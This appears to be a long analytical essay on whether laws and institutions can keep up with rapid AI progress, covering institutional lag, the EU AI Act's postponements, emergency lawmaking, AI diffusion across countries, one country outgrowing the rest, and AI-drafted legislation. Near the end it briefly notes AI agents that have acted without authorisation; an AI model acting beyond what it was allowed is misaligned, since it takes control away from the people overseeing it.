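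In a second thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the century at its normal length and shorten the time people have to think. They imagine that everyone between 1925 and 2025 was awake for one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. During the missile crisis, each of Kennedy's advisers would have had about 22 waking hours instead of 217. The two experiments describe the same situation, because what matters is how much technology changes per hour of human thought.

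Both experiments leave out how technology helps governments. In the real twentieth century, governments used telephones, aircraft and computers to make decisions faster. The superpowers set up a direct communications link in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The useful question is therefore how much technology speeds institutions up.

### The power loom and the Factory Act

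Edmund Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785. Forty-eight years later, the Factory Act of 1833 became the first British law both to limit children's hours in textile mills and to appoint paid government inspectors to enforce the limits. That gap is one measure of institutional lag, the time between a technology's arrival and the laws or organisations that deal with its effects.

If institutions work faster, the lag gets shorter. If technology moves faster, more change fits into each year of it. So the amount of change during the lag, measured in years at the old pace, is 48 multiplied by the speed of technology and divided by the speed of institutions. With technology at ten times its old speed, the results are:

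| Speed of institutions | Length of the lag | Change during the lag, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 years | 480 |
| Three times faster | 16 years | 160 |
| Ten times faster | 4.8 years | 48 |

For a sense of scale, Henry VIII reigned 480 years ago. Legislators who worked three times as fast as their predecessors would still face more than three times as much change as the reformers of 1833 did, because technology would have sped up even more.

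The top row assumes that technology moves ten times faster for half a century, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for only about a decade of this. If technology then returned to its old pace, a 48-year lag would contain 138 years of change at that pace, 100 from the fast decade and 38 from the years after it. A 16-year lag would contain 106. Institutions that moved three times faster would gain much less than the table suggests, because even the shorter lag would last longer than the fast decade. They would have to act within that decade to make a large difference.

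The 48-year figure is also somewhat arbitrary. Cartwright's loom worked badly, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with about 100,000 in 1833. Counting from 1813 gives a lag of 20 years. The Act mostly affected spinning mills, which were older than the loom, and counting from the first of those gives about 60 years. The same multiplication applies to all three figures.

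A long lag harms the people who live through it, and the 1833 Factory Act shows why a lag is also harder to close when much changes during it. The law caught up with the mills because reformers collected evidence, Parliament held inquiries, and legislators replaced weak laws with a stronger one. This worked because the problem stayed roughly the same for long enough. Children in 1833 were working long hours at machines much like those of twenty years earlier, so the testimony a parliamentary committee heard in 1832 still described the mills that the Act would govern. If workplaces had changed ten times as fast, the committee might have been hearing about mills that no longer existed. Even at the old pace, lags may not always close.

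A general duty to take care survives changes in technology much better than a rule that names a particular machine or sets a numerical threshold. The negligence principle from the ginger beer case, for example, later covered a careless lift repair without any new statute. Specific rules go out of date when the product changes, but many safety rules have to be specific because an inspector needs something definite to check.

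How much this matters depends on the scenario. Under slow diffusion, homes and workplaces change at roughly the old pace even if laboratories advance much faster, so the multiplication hardly applies to most laws, though it might still apply to weapons. In the compressed decade and under general automation, it applies to nearly everything.

### What a shorter critical juncture does

The argument about lags is about how much change happens before people act. A related worry is that the choices they make in a hurry would have unusually lasting effects. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen judge a critical juncture by its effect on one particular outcome, and they propose a two-part measure of how critical it was. The first part, the probability jump, reflects both how much the juncture raised the chance of the outcome and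 how close to certain the outcome became. The second, temporal leverage, is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself.

They combine the two in a formula:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(L / J)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. J is the length of the juncture, and L is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps events from getting enormous scores merely because they happened long ago.

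Capoccia and Kelemen compare a decision that raised the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 years beforehand with one that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 only hours beforehand. If the first took one year and came ten years before the outcome, and the second took one hour and came six hours before it, the first scores about 0.76 on their formula and the second about 0.09. The earlier decision was therefore far more critical, even though the outcome was still uncertain after it. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate these scores, because nobody can give exact probabilities for the past. They offer the formula as a way to make disagreements clearer.

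The formula is useful for thinking about acceleration because it depends on the ratio of L to J. A ten-year juncture that raises the probability of some outcome a century later from 0.1 to 0.6 has a ratio of 10 and again scores 0.76. If everything sped up tenfold, the juncture would last one year and the outcome would come ten years later, so the ratio and the score would not change. But if the juncture shrank to a year while its consequences still took a century, the ratio would be 100 and the score would double to 1.52. Constitutions, treaties and property rights can last for generations, so quick decisions about them could fit the second case.

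The calculation assumes the probability jump is fixed, but a shorter juncture could change it too. Capoccia and Kelemen think that the longer a juncture lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return and limit what leaders can do, so people in a short juncture would have more freedom. But leaders with no time to think may adopt a plan somebody has already written, in which case the important choice came earlier. If haste meant that the one-year juncture raised the probability only to about 0.41 instead of 0.6, its score would be no higher than that of the ten-year one.

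Their main example is Germany in January 1933. Drawing on the historian Henry Turner, they argue that democracy could no longer be saved by then, but that a military government was still a real alternative to Hitler. About a dozen men made the decisions that led to his appointment as chancellor on 30 January, and this one-month juncture produced a regime that lasted twelve years.

Choices that hardly anyone regards as important can also have lasting effects. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded what became the European Union, included a procedure that lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it. The governments that signed the treaty did not foresee that the court would use the resulting steady flow of cases to build something close to a federal legal order. Negotiators who had to settle many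 treaties in a few months would probably let more provisions like this one through without examining them.

### What limits the speed of politics

Some political processes could go much faster if people wanted them to, but others could not, depending on why they take so long.

Laws set the dates of elections and the length of terms in office. If technology advanced ten times as fast, an American president's four-year term would contain 40 years of technological change at the old pace. Parliaments can shorten many waiting periods, and in some countries they can call early elections. But fixed terms stop those in power from choosing when to face the voters, and a country that made terms flexible to keep up with technology would lose that protection.

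MacAskill and Moorhouse give a smaller example, a rule that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must announce meetings of its expert advisers at least 15 days in advance. They suggest that this rule may explain why the advisers did not meet to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the companies announced their trial results in 2020. That is doubtful, because Pfizer did not apply for authorisation until 20 November and the FDA's staff spent the next three weeks checking the trial data. The review would probably have taken just as long without the rule.

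Deliberation takes as long as people need to read, answer and persuade one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, host Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this might help somewhat but would fall far short of what was needed. Shifts could let Congress handle more bills, but they would not get any single bill through faster if the same members still had to understand it before voting.

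Litigation is slower still, because each side needs time to prepare an answer and the losing side can appeal. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that people could rely on European law in their own national courts, and that it overrode conflicting national laws. According to Capoccia and Kelemen, courts and governments across the member states did not accept both doctrines until 1979. If change came ten times as fast, 160 years' worth would happen in those sixteen years.

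Lawmakers who learn by trial and error have to wait for the effects of each policy to appear. In 1802 Britain limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills, but it left enforcement to unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates, and the law achieved little. An 1819 act banned children under nine from cotton mills and had the same weakness. Legislators took 31 years and two failed laws to conclude that they had to pay inspectors. AI could shorten this process where a simulation can predict the result, but in other cases nobody can make the evidence arrive sooner. MacAskill remarks that an ideal trial of how diet early in life affects lifespan would take 70 years, and the effects of growing up with an AI tutor would not be clear until about the time the child had grown up.

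Some changes to laws and institutions happen only as one generation replaces another. American campaigners formally demanded votes for women at a convention in 1848, and the Constitution guaranteed them in 1920, when almost everyone who had signed the convention's declaration was dead. People do change their minds, so turnover was only part of the reason, but many of the men who voted for the amendment had grown up with the idea. Faster technology could slow this process down. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. If judges, politicians and voters lived longer, their opinions would influence the law for longer.

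### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, shows several of these limits. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The rules were to take effect in stages so that companies and governments could prepare.

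*The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, lists several deadlines that officials missed. A code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models was due on 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. Each member state had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but almost a year later only a handful had told the Commission whom to contact. Technical standards, which tell a company in detail how to comply, were also late.

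In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, and the EU did so the following summer:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2027 | August 2028 |

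The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists some transitional dates as late as December 2030. The Act's rules on hiring will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them, unless the EU changes the date again. If the length of machine-learning task that AI can do keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow roughly fivefold during the 16-month postponement of the hiring rules alone.

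The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Legislators had written the rules, but the organisations that had to make them usable had not kept up. The amendment itself passed quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 16 June 2026, at the first of three possible readings, and the law took effect on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal. The old rules would have started applying six days later, so in this case a fixed date made politicians hurry.

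The law that European legislators passed in a hurry was mostly a postponement. Critics, including experts and members of the European Parliament whom Euronews quoted in 2025, regretted the delay. But the same law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2026. So legislators could add a protection in months when the harm was easy to see and nearly everyone condemned it. Creating 27 national systems of supervision for less visible harms, such as unfair screening of job applicants, is taking much longer.

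### Governments in a hurry

Governments have often moved much faster in emergencies, which counts against the claim that institutions are slow by nature. Franklin Roosevelt became US president on 4 March 1933, while banks were failing across the country. Five days later, Congress passed an emergency banking law. The House of Representatives debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members had no copy to read. Within roughly a hundred days, Congress had passed fifteen major laws, including laws that regulated banks, paid farmers to grow less and created public works jobs.

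After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American car makers stopped producing civilian cars within about ten weeks and converted their factories to war work. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the FDA authorised a vaccine eleven months later. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps, took about four years. Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion two weeks after the president declared a national emergency.

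Much of this speed came from earlier preparation. Officials left over from the previous administration had drafted much of the banking law, and researchers had worked for decades on the type of vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech used. Nearly everyone also agreed that there was an emergency and that the immediate goal was to reopen the banks in one case and to stop the virus in the other. And legislators gave a great deal of power and money to the executive, which can act without waiting for a vote.

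The amount of scrutiny lost to speed varied. COVID-19 vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping the stages of testing, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The developers still ran a trial with more than 40,000 people, and the FDA's advisers debated the results in public. Even so, a rare heart inflammation became apparent only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine.

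Other fast decisions went worse. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court struck down one of the main laws of the Hundred Days in 1935, although the deposit insurance that Congress created in the same weeks still protects bank customers. In February 1942, about ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed an order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, most of them American citizens. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1988, 46 years later, which is nearly as long as Britain took to get from the power loom to the Factory Act.

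On 23 March 1933, two weeks after Congress passed the banking law, Germany passed the most damaging fast law of the period, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The vote took one day, with stormtroopers in the building and the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding. The law was supposed to expire after four years, but the regime kept renewing it. A legislature can act fast by giving up its role, so speed alone is a poor measure of whether institutions are coping.

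Governments have acted quickly in emergencies, which is evidence that politics is slow partly by choice, but the conditions that let them do so might not hold during an intelligence explosion. People could disagree about whether there was an emergency, since the same technology would be curing diseases and making some people rich. Few draft laws would be ready for new problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect many hard decisions in quick succession over several years, and a country that governed by emergency powers for a decade would have changed its form of government.

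China might be a better test than a short crisis, because it changed rapidly for a long time. Its economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, doubling every seven years, and the state adapted without collapsing. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill suggests that about this rate of growth would be good, partly because the world has experience of it. He expects an intelligence explosion to be faster and thinks it should be slowed down. China was also mostly adopting technologies that richer countries had already used and regulated, so its officials could see what had gone wrong elsewhere, which nobody could do with inventions that were new to the whole world.

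### AI as an aid to deliberation

AI might also help laws and institutions change faster. An AI system can summarise thousands of responses to a public consultation overnight, translate a draft into every official language of the EU, or check whether a new clause contradicts an old one. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building tools for forecasting, advice and negotiation now, so that people are used to them before an intelligence explosion begins. A system with information on what each party would accept might find a compromise that tired negotiators would miss. Officials may also use AI to write the rules themselves, which raises separate questions about power and influence.

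The gain depends on how much of the process AI can do. Suppose that half of the eight months the EU took to amend the AI Act went on drafting, reading and translating, and AI did all of that instantly. The process would still take four months, making it only twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time.

Much of the remaining time goes to things that better information doesn't speed up. Legislators disagree because they represent people with different interests, and summarizing the dispute doesn't settle it. Voters have to hear about a proposal and decide whether they can accept it. AI hardly changes the length of fixed terms or how quickly one generation replaces another, but it could help with trial and error by predicting some of a policy's effects before anyone tries it.

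People could save more time by letting AI systems decide and checking only a sample of the results. MacAskill imagines most workers becoming managers of this kind, and political decision-making growing tenfold or a hundredfold, though he doesn't expect it to happen. A legislator who approves a thousand AI-written decisions a day after reading ten has delegated the other 990. That might work well for routine permits, but using it to decide who controls the most powerful AI systems would give up the scrutiny that made deliberation worth having.

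Governments would probably also adopt these tools more slowly than companies. MacAskill cites data privacy and procurement rules, and he and Wiblin agree that many people would object to handing political power to an AI system. A company can change its software in a month, while a ministry may need a tender, a security review and sometimes a new law. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove such obstacles in advance, but ministries would have to do this through the same slow procedures, before most people saw any reason to hurry.

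## What near-simultaneous spread across countries changes

When Parliament passed the Factory Act in 1833, most countries had few or no textile mills. As they built mills, they could study the British law and its effects and decide what to copy. People who worry about a fast AI transition often say that no country will have this chance with AI, because it will reach all of them at about the same time.

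### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, tracked 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and put the average at 41 years.

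These averages combine very long delays with very short ones. Comin (2016) notes that spindles and steamships spread slowly everywhere, and much more slowly outside the West, whereas mobile phones and the Internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other.

Countries differ in how intensively they use a technology as well as in when they get it. Graphs of the number of telephones in each country over time have roughly the same shape, but some start later and some stay lower. Economists can describe each country with two numbers, one for the delay before a technology arrives and one for how intensively people use it afterwards. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries the delays in poor and rich countries converged, while the gap in intensity of use widened. In their account, delays explain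 much of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain it in the twentieth.

### What the delays made possible

Industrialization reached countries at different times, so later ones could learn from earlier ones, though they did not always do so. France restricted child labour in factories in 1841 but left enforcement to unpaid volunteers, an approach that had already failed in Britain. It did not appoint paid inspectors until 1874. From the 1890s, Japanese officials argued that a factory law would spare their country the labour conflicts of Europe, but factory owners resisted and the law did not take effect until 1916.

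Social insurance was a more successful example of one country learning from another's earlier attempt. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883, followed by accident insurance and pensions. Although Britain had industrialised first, David Lloyd George, then its finance minister, went to Germany in 1908 to see how the system worked, and Britain passed its own compulsory insurance law in 1911.

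Latecomers can copy what worked elsewhere and avoid what failed, but only if they can see the results of the first attempt before they have to choose, and only if they face a similar enough problem.

Delays also let leading countries dominate others. In the Opium War of 1839–1842, British steamships towed warships up Chinese rivers, and China had nothing comparable. American steam warships helped force Japan to open its ports in 1854. Half a century later, Japan used battleships bought from Britain to destroy a Russian fleet. Such cases show that a country with a technological lead can impose terms on the rest, provided the lead lasts long enough for the country to use it.

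### How quickly people have taken up AI

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people in most countries on the same day in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools in less than three years, and the tools spread faster than the Internet, the personal computer or the smartphone. In earlier work, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopt a technology sooner if they already have its predecessors. This may partly explain the speed, since a chatbot needs little more than a phone and an Internet connection.

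Microsoft now publishes quarterly estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. These are figures for the second quarter of 2026, from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* and, for the United States and Germany, Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*:

| Country | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
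| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Germany | 32.3% |
| Mexico | 21.4% |
| Brazil | 20.2% |
| World | 18.8% |

Microsoft derives the estimates from anonymised data on its own platforms and adjusts them for differences in devices and Internet access. The estimates count anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so they are a poor measure of how much people rely on it. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft also leaves out some newer services, and its next report will probably raise China's figure, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

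Other estimates are much higher. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports that Stanford University researchers put the share at about 53 percent of the world's population. The two teams must be counting different things, so comparisons between countries and dates are safer within one series.

Microsoft's series shows a widening gap between the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the Global South. The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the last from Blu Radio, and the ratio is simple division:

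| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown steadily, but the ratio has hardly changed, so use has grown at about the same proportional rate in both groups. Much of the difference comes from an older technology, the Internet, which about 90 percent of people in the North use, compared with 66 percent in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, the gap was about 12 points overall but about 7 points among Internet users.

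At the latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need almost four years to reach the North's current level. AI now reaches the South with almost no delay, but the South still uses it less. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for earlier technologies.

### Use and control

People everywhere can adopt a technology at the same time without their governments having equal control over it. The United States is only 21st in Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use, yet its companies make most of the leading models. A country that bought steam engines in 1850 owned them and could keep running them after a quarrel with the seller, whereas a chatbot runs in its provider's data centre, and the provider can change or withdraw it.

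South Korea shows how much the provider's decisions matter. AI use there rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. OpenAI, based in San Francisco, decided when Koreans got that improvement.

Few countries could build such a model themselves. In a 2025 report, Microsoft identified seven countries with models near the frontier and estimated that the United States and China had 86 percent of the world's data centre capacity. In a 2025 sample of AI supercomputers compiled by Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. Companies owned most of the computing power in the sample. Even the leaders depend on others, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

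Open-weight models spread control more widely because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. It also estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the free, openly licensed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gained users in China, Russia, Iran and much of Africa, where American services are often unavailable or expensive.

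A government that has downloaded an open model can keep it whatever the developer does, but it has no right to the next version and still needs chips to run the model. The measured lag covers only models that companies have released. If a company uses its best system only internally, the true lag is longer, and outsiders may not know by how much.

### Learning when everybody is affected at once

Countries can sometimes learn from a first mover even when something spreads almost everywhere at once, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The virus reached most countries within about three months. A British trial that began in March 2020 showed by June that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and hospitals abroad soon adopted it. But most governments decided within weeks whether to close schools, long before anyone could measure how much children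 would fall behind. Sweden kept its schools for younger children open, but evidence of how those children fared came too late to affect other countries' first decisions.

The important factor in both cases was whether results arrived before people had to choose, and the same applies to AI. A country can probably learn within a year whether another country's law against fake intimate images is working. But most countries will have to decide about AI tutors before the first children to use them have grown up.

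Regulators and governments can probably learn more from earlier adopters than the phrase "all at once" suggests. Firms and industries still adopt AI at different times, so a hospital regulator can watch what happens in banking. Use also differs between countries, so Brazil can study the United Arab Emirates, where the share of people using AI is more than three times as high. However, a high share of occasional users is little guide to what happens when AI does a large part of a country's work.

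Governments are trying different rules at the same time. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The EU regulates AI according to the risk of each use, though it has postponed much of its law. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In one respect, these rules are easier to compare than rules adopted years apart, because the technology is the same in each place. A French official comparing French mills in 1841 with British mills in 1833 also had to allow for eight years of other changes.

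AI companies sell the same model in many countries and may follow one jurisdiction's rule everywhere to save trouble, which makes it hard to see what the rule achieved by comparing countries. Such comparisons also cannot show which country's rules prevent a global disaster. If someone used AI to design a dangerous virus, the virus would spread to other countries whatever their rules.

Information also travels faster than it did when Lloyd George crossed Germany by train. A ministry can now read a foreign law in translation on the day it is published. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law much like California's, less than three months after California's governor signed the original. But California's law did not take effect until January 2026, so New York copied the text before the law had produced any results.

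The lag between closed and open models might give governments a more useful warning. A government that tests a new closed model learns roughly what people will be able to download some months later, when no company can withdraw it. A lag of three to seven months leaves little time to respond. The EU took about eight months to amend its AI Act, which was quick by its standards.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

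All of this assumes that the leading companies keep selling AI abroad. If they stopped, the old delays could return, and with them the power that leading countries had in the nineteenth century. Tom Davidson, a colleague of MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought, considers an extreme version in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

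Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would be new labour and would produce still more output. In his simplified model, a country's output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

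Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and that k is 0.05:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
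| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

In year 10, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can describe only the period before growth reaches physical limits. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade raises the share of world output a country would need to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the United States kept its 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output first. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces about one unit for every three produced elsewhere, and an eightfold rise relative to the others would make that eight for every three,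 or roughly 70 percent of the total. But Britain started from a tiny share and, on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, never had more than about a tenth of world output, so its history is weak support for the idea that any country could pass half.

Separating from the rest of the world would also shrink a country's economy, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds, so a leader that had more than half of world output would still be ahead. American output fell by a little under a third in the Great Depression. Davidson thinks a government might accept the larger fall if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It would have to make that decision based on a forecast, though he notes that it could separate gradually or use the threat of separation to get a favourable trade deal.

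The objection he takes most seriously is that others would copy the technology. DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training techniques, and other companies could reproduce OpenAI's o1 more easily once OpenAI had published a single graph of its performance. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. AI companies would also want foreign customers. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI system would earn the most by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would then be in Germany. Preventing this would mean banning profitable sales, which would make Americans and everyone else poorer.

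Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies, which already produces more than half of world output, is most likely to make one, by extending today's export controls on chips to exclude authoritarian countries. The United States and its allies did something similar after the Second World War, when the United States sent machinery and technical advisers to Western Europe and an allied committee restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet economy fell behind, but the Soviet Union obtained a good deal of the technology anyway, partly through spies.

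Spying might not work as well against a company whose researchers are AI systems. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that leaks would mostly stop because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This assumes the company can stop its AI systems from leaking and its rivals from breaking into its computers, and that its discoveries are hard to work out from the products it sells.

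A lead of a few months would also matter more than it does now. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Even a lead that large might not give a country much power over its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, yet in those years the Soviet Union took control of much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A lead in AI could be easier to use, because it could make a country richer without any fighting, but the country would still have to build factories for its new designs.

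Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on advanced AI that acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company's stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson estimates that the stock would double once a year just after AI matches human workers, and at that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion when the rival caught up. He later added that a burst of software progress beforehand could make much faster doubling more plausible.

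A lead gained this way might also outlast the period of rapid growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and Davidson suggests that a country far ahead could claim most of the rest by building in space. Other countries might eventually copy its machines, but by then it would already have claimed the energy.

The leader could be an authoritarian state. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that such states might build up industry faster by forcing higher savings or ignoring environmental rules.

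Davidson deliberately leaves out how other governments would respond, which may matter more than the economics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes the hopeful possibility that rapid growth would ease tensions by making resources less scarce, and that AI would help states check that others were keeping arms control agreements. Both are more plausible if every country is growing. A nuclear-armed state that expected to fall to 1 percent of world output would have a strong reason to threaten the leader early, while the threat could still work, and it might have only months to decide.

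## AI that drafts rules and takes part in politics

The machines that earlier governments regulated took no part in politics, although their owners did. The owner of a power loom, for example, could draft an amendment to the Factory Act or argue with an inspector. AI systems can write laws and argue for them, and in a few recent cases they have done things that nobody authorised. The history of regulation is still a partial guide to AI, because AI can be involved in politics in four ways, and not all of them are new.

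Owners of a profitable technology can use their profits to influence politicians. In the late 1860s, while the American government was subsidising the Union Pacific railway, Congressman Oakes Ames sold colleagues cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, the company building it. When AI companies lobby, they are doing what railways did, perhaps with more money.

Officials can use AI to draft or analyse rules. Clerks, lawyers and lobbyists have always helped them with this, but one person can now get a plausible draft law in seconds, including provisions that no person thought of.

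Officials can also let AI make decisions. Governments have long left some decisions to machines such as speed cameras, which apply rules that somebody wrote down. But a chatbot can apply a criterion as vague as "wasteful", and nobody can predict exactly what it will count as wasteful.

AI systems can also act without authorisation. A partial precedent is a program that a student released onto the Internet in 1988, which spread much faster than he intended and disrupted thousands of computers. But that program only repeated steps he had written, while AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can work out new steps themselves.

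### Laws and rules drafted with AI

In the best-known early case, Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt in 2023 asking for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged, without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it. The 36-member council passed it unanimously in October, and he revealed its origin only after it took effect in November. The ordinance was short and uncontroversial, so the case mainly shows that legislators may not notice when a machine has written the text they are voting on.

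The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reported that the government announced in 2025 that it would use AI to draft new laws and review existing ones. In November 2026 the minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, still described the system as under development, according to the state news agency WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026). She said it is meant to shorten rulemaking by up to 70 percent. The government has already launched 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation for ministers, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026).

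Kazakhstan went further in November 2026, when its parliament announced a draft law on children's online safety written partly by a model with access to more than 800,000 legal acts. According to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, the draft contains more than 120 amendments and has gone to the government for review. One deputy said that AI does not determine the content of policy. The deputy speaker said that the AI platform had helped develop the measures, including parental controls on all platforms. Both statements can be true if the deputies and lawyers who reviewed the draft would have rejected a bad idea, but it is hard to judge from outside whether they would have.

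European Parliament President Roberta Metsola takes a similar position. She accepts that AI can help to draft amendments but wants members to remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

Many legislators already use AI without announcing it. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used a program that detects AI text to estimate that AI had drafted a tenth of the words in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. It also cites an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports that university researchers found signs of AI in only 243 of 4,200 British speeches, or about 6 percent, and in nearly 10 percent of motions in the Swedish parliament. The researchers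 counted a speech if any of it seemed AI-assisted, so their British figure should be higher than The Economist's if both teams were detecting the same thing. They looked for phrases typical of chatbots, which careful editing removes, so they may have missed some AI-assisted speeches.

The US Transportation Department plans to have AI draft regulations. Staff saw a demonstration in December 2025, and the department has already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not published when ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026) appeared. The department's top lawyer said it did not need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*.

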